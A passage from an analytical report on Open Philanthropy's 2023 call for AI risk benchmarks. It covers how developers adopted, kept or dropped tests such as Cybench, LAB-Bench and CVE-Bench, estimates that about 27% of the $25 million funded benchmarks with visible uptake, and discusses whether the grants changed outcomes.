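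Baack and colleagues found that criticism did little to reduce a benchmark's popularity. In July 2025, FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that report. This and OpenAI's use of the first version of CVE-Bench suggest that errors don't lead developers to quickly drop a test they have adopted.

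### What developers say about their choices

Developers could settle much of this by explaining how they choose tests. OpenAI's account of why it uses its three cyber tests is the most detailed known example. When Anthropic offered to fund outside teams in 2024, it asked for efficient tests with thousands of tasks. LAB-Bench comes close to that description, but Anthropic used Cybench for years even though it has only 40 tasks.

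Such explanations are rare. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers on how fully they disclosed the context of their tests, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.10 for justifying their methods and measures, roughly a minimal explanation, and 0.15 for disclosing how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero on the second item, including the OpenAI and Anthropic cards in the sample and the joint US and UK reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

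A missing score is just as hard to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published results on MMLU, the old general-knowledge exam. Saturation is the obvious reason, but the paper notes that a developer might also omit a test because of its cost or because the result doesn't suit how it wants to present the model. Anthropic's statement that Cybench was no longer informative enough is useful because developers often drop a test without comment.

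### The share of funding with visible uptake

The money behind the three adopted benchmarks gives a rough measure of the call's results. Good Ventures lists $2,946,250 for FutureHouse and $2,937,000 for Stanford, and Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Foundation* records another $800,000:

$2,946,250 + $2,937,000 + $800,000 = $6,683,250

$6,683,250 / $25,000,000 ≈ 27%

So about 27% of the $25 million went to grants with a confirmed or probable link to a benchmark that developers and governments visibly used. The figure depends on several choices:

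- Leaving out the Illinois grant, whose link to CVE-Bench is only probable, lowers the share to 24%.
- Adding Daniel Kang's second grant, which he received after CVE-Bench came out, raises it to 28%.
- Using only the grants that can be identified raises it to 32%. There are 23 of these, worth $21.1 million, including Open Philanthropy's $74,132 grant to the University of Minnesota for tests of legal work.
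- Counting grants instead of dollars gives 3 out of 23, or 13%.
- Counting only CVE-Bench, the clearest case of a benchmark that a developer relied on in a threshold decision, gives 3%.

None of these figures measures value for money. If Open Philanthropy had paid Stanford twice as much for the same benchmark, the share of funding with visible uptake would have risen from 27% to 34%, even though the funder would have got less for its money.

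The calculation also counts each grant in full, although the Stanford team must have done most of its work on Cybench before the award. It leaves out private use and any benchmark that improved the public debate without appearing in a system card. It also gives a score that developers only reported the same weight as one that helped lead to new safeguards.

To judge value for money, a funder would need to know how much the benchmark improved decisions and what else the money could have bought. If the $37,000 baseline from the SecureBio grant helped even one developer set a sensible pass mark, it may have been a better use of money than some grants fifty times as large, but it would barely change a share calculated in dollars.

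### What would have happened without the grants

A grant makes a difference only if the benchmark would have been worse, later or never built without it. Nobody has published evidence on this for the 2023 call, and the answer may well differ between the three adopted benchmarks.

Cybench came out the month after the award, so the Stanford team might have released something similar without the money, unless the prospect of a grant was why they started. If they hadn't released anything similar, testers could have used NYU CTF Bench, which was already public but appears to be easier. Zhang and colleagues compared one of its tasks with the highest difficulty rating to a Cybench task that the fastest human team had solved in 45 minutes. Cybench also had much harder tasks, which models were still failing in US AISI's tests, so government testers using NYU CTF Bench instead would probably have needed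 a replacement sooner.

FutureHouse had other donors and its own reasons to measure progress in biology, so it might have built part of LAB-Bench anyway. OpenAI could have used a private test of web hacking instead of CVE-Bench and might have reached the same decisions. But CAISI couldn't have run that test on Chinese models, and outsiders couldn't have found errors in it.

The most plausible effect of the grants is therefore that good tests were public, and perhaps that they arrived earlier. This benefit is real, but smaller than that of tests that wouldn't otherwise exist in any form. Useful public benchmarks also appeared without the call's money. RE-Bench, for example, came from METR, which isn't among the call's known grantees. When Open Philanthropy announced its second call, it gave RE-Bench and Cybench as its two examples of challenging tests relevant to risk.

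Open Philanthropy could use its own records to investigate whether its grants made a difference. It presumably rejected some proposals that were almost as good as the ones it funded, and those applicants are the closest available evidence of what researchers do without the money. If many of them built their benchmarks anyway, and developers used those benchmarks about as often, the grants probably changed little. The case for the grants would be much stronger if most of the rejected projects never happened. The comparison would be rough, because only 23 grants are known and the funder may have picked the better teams.
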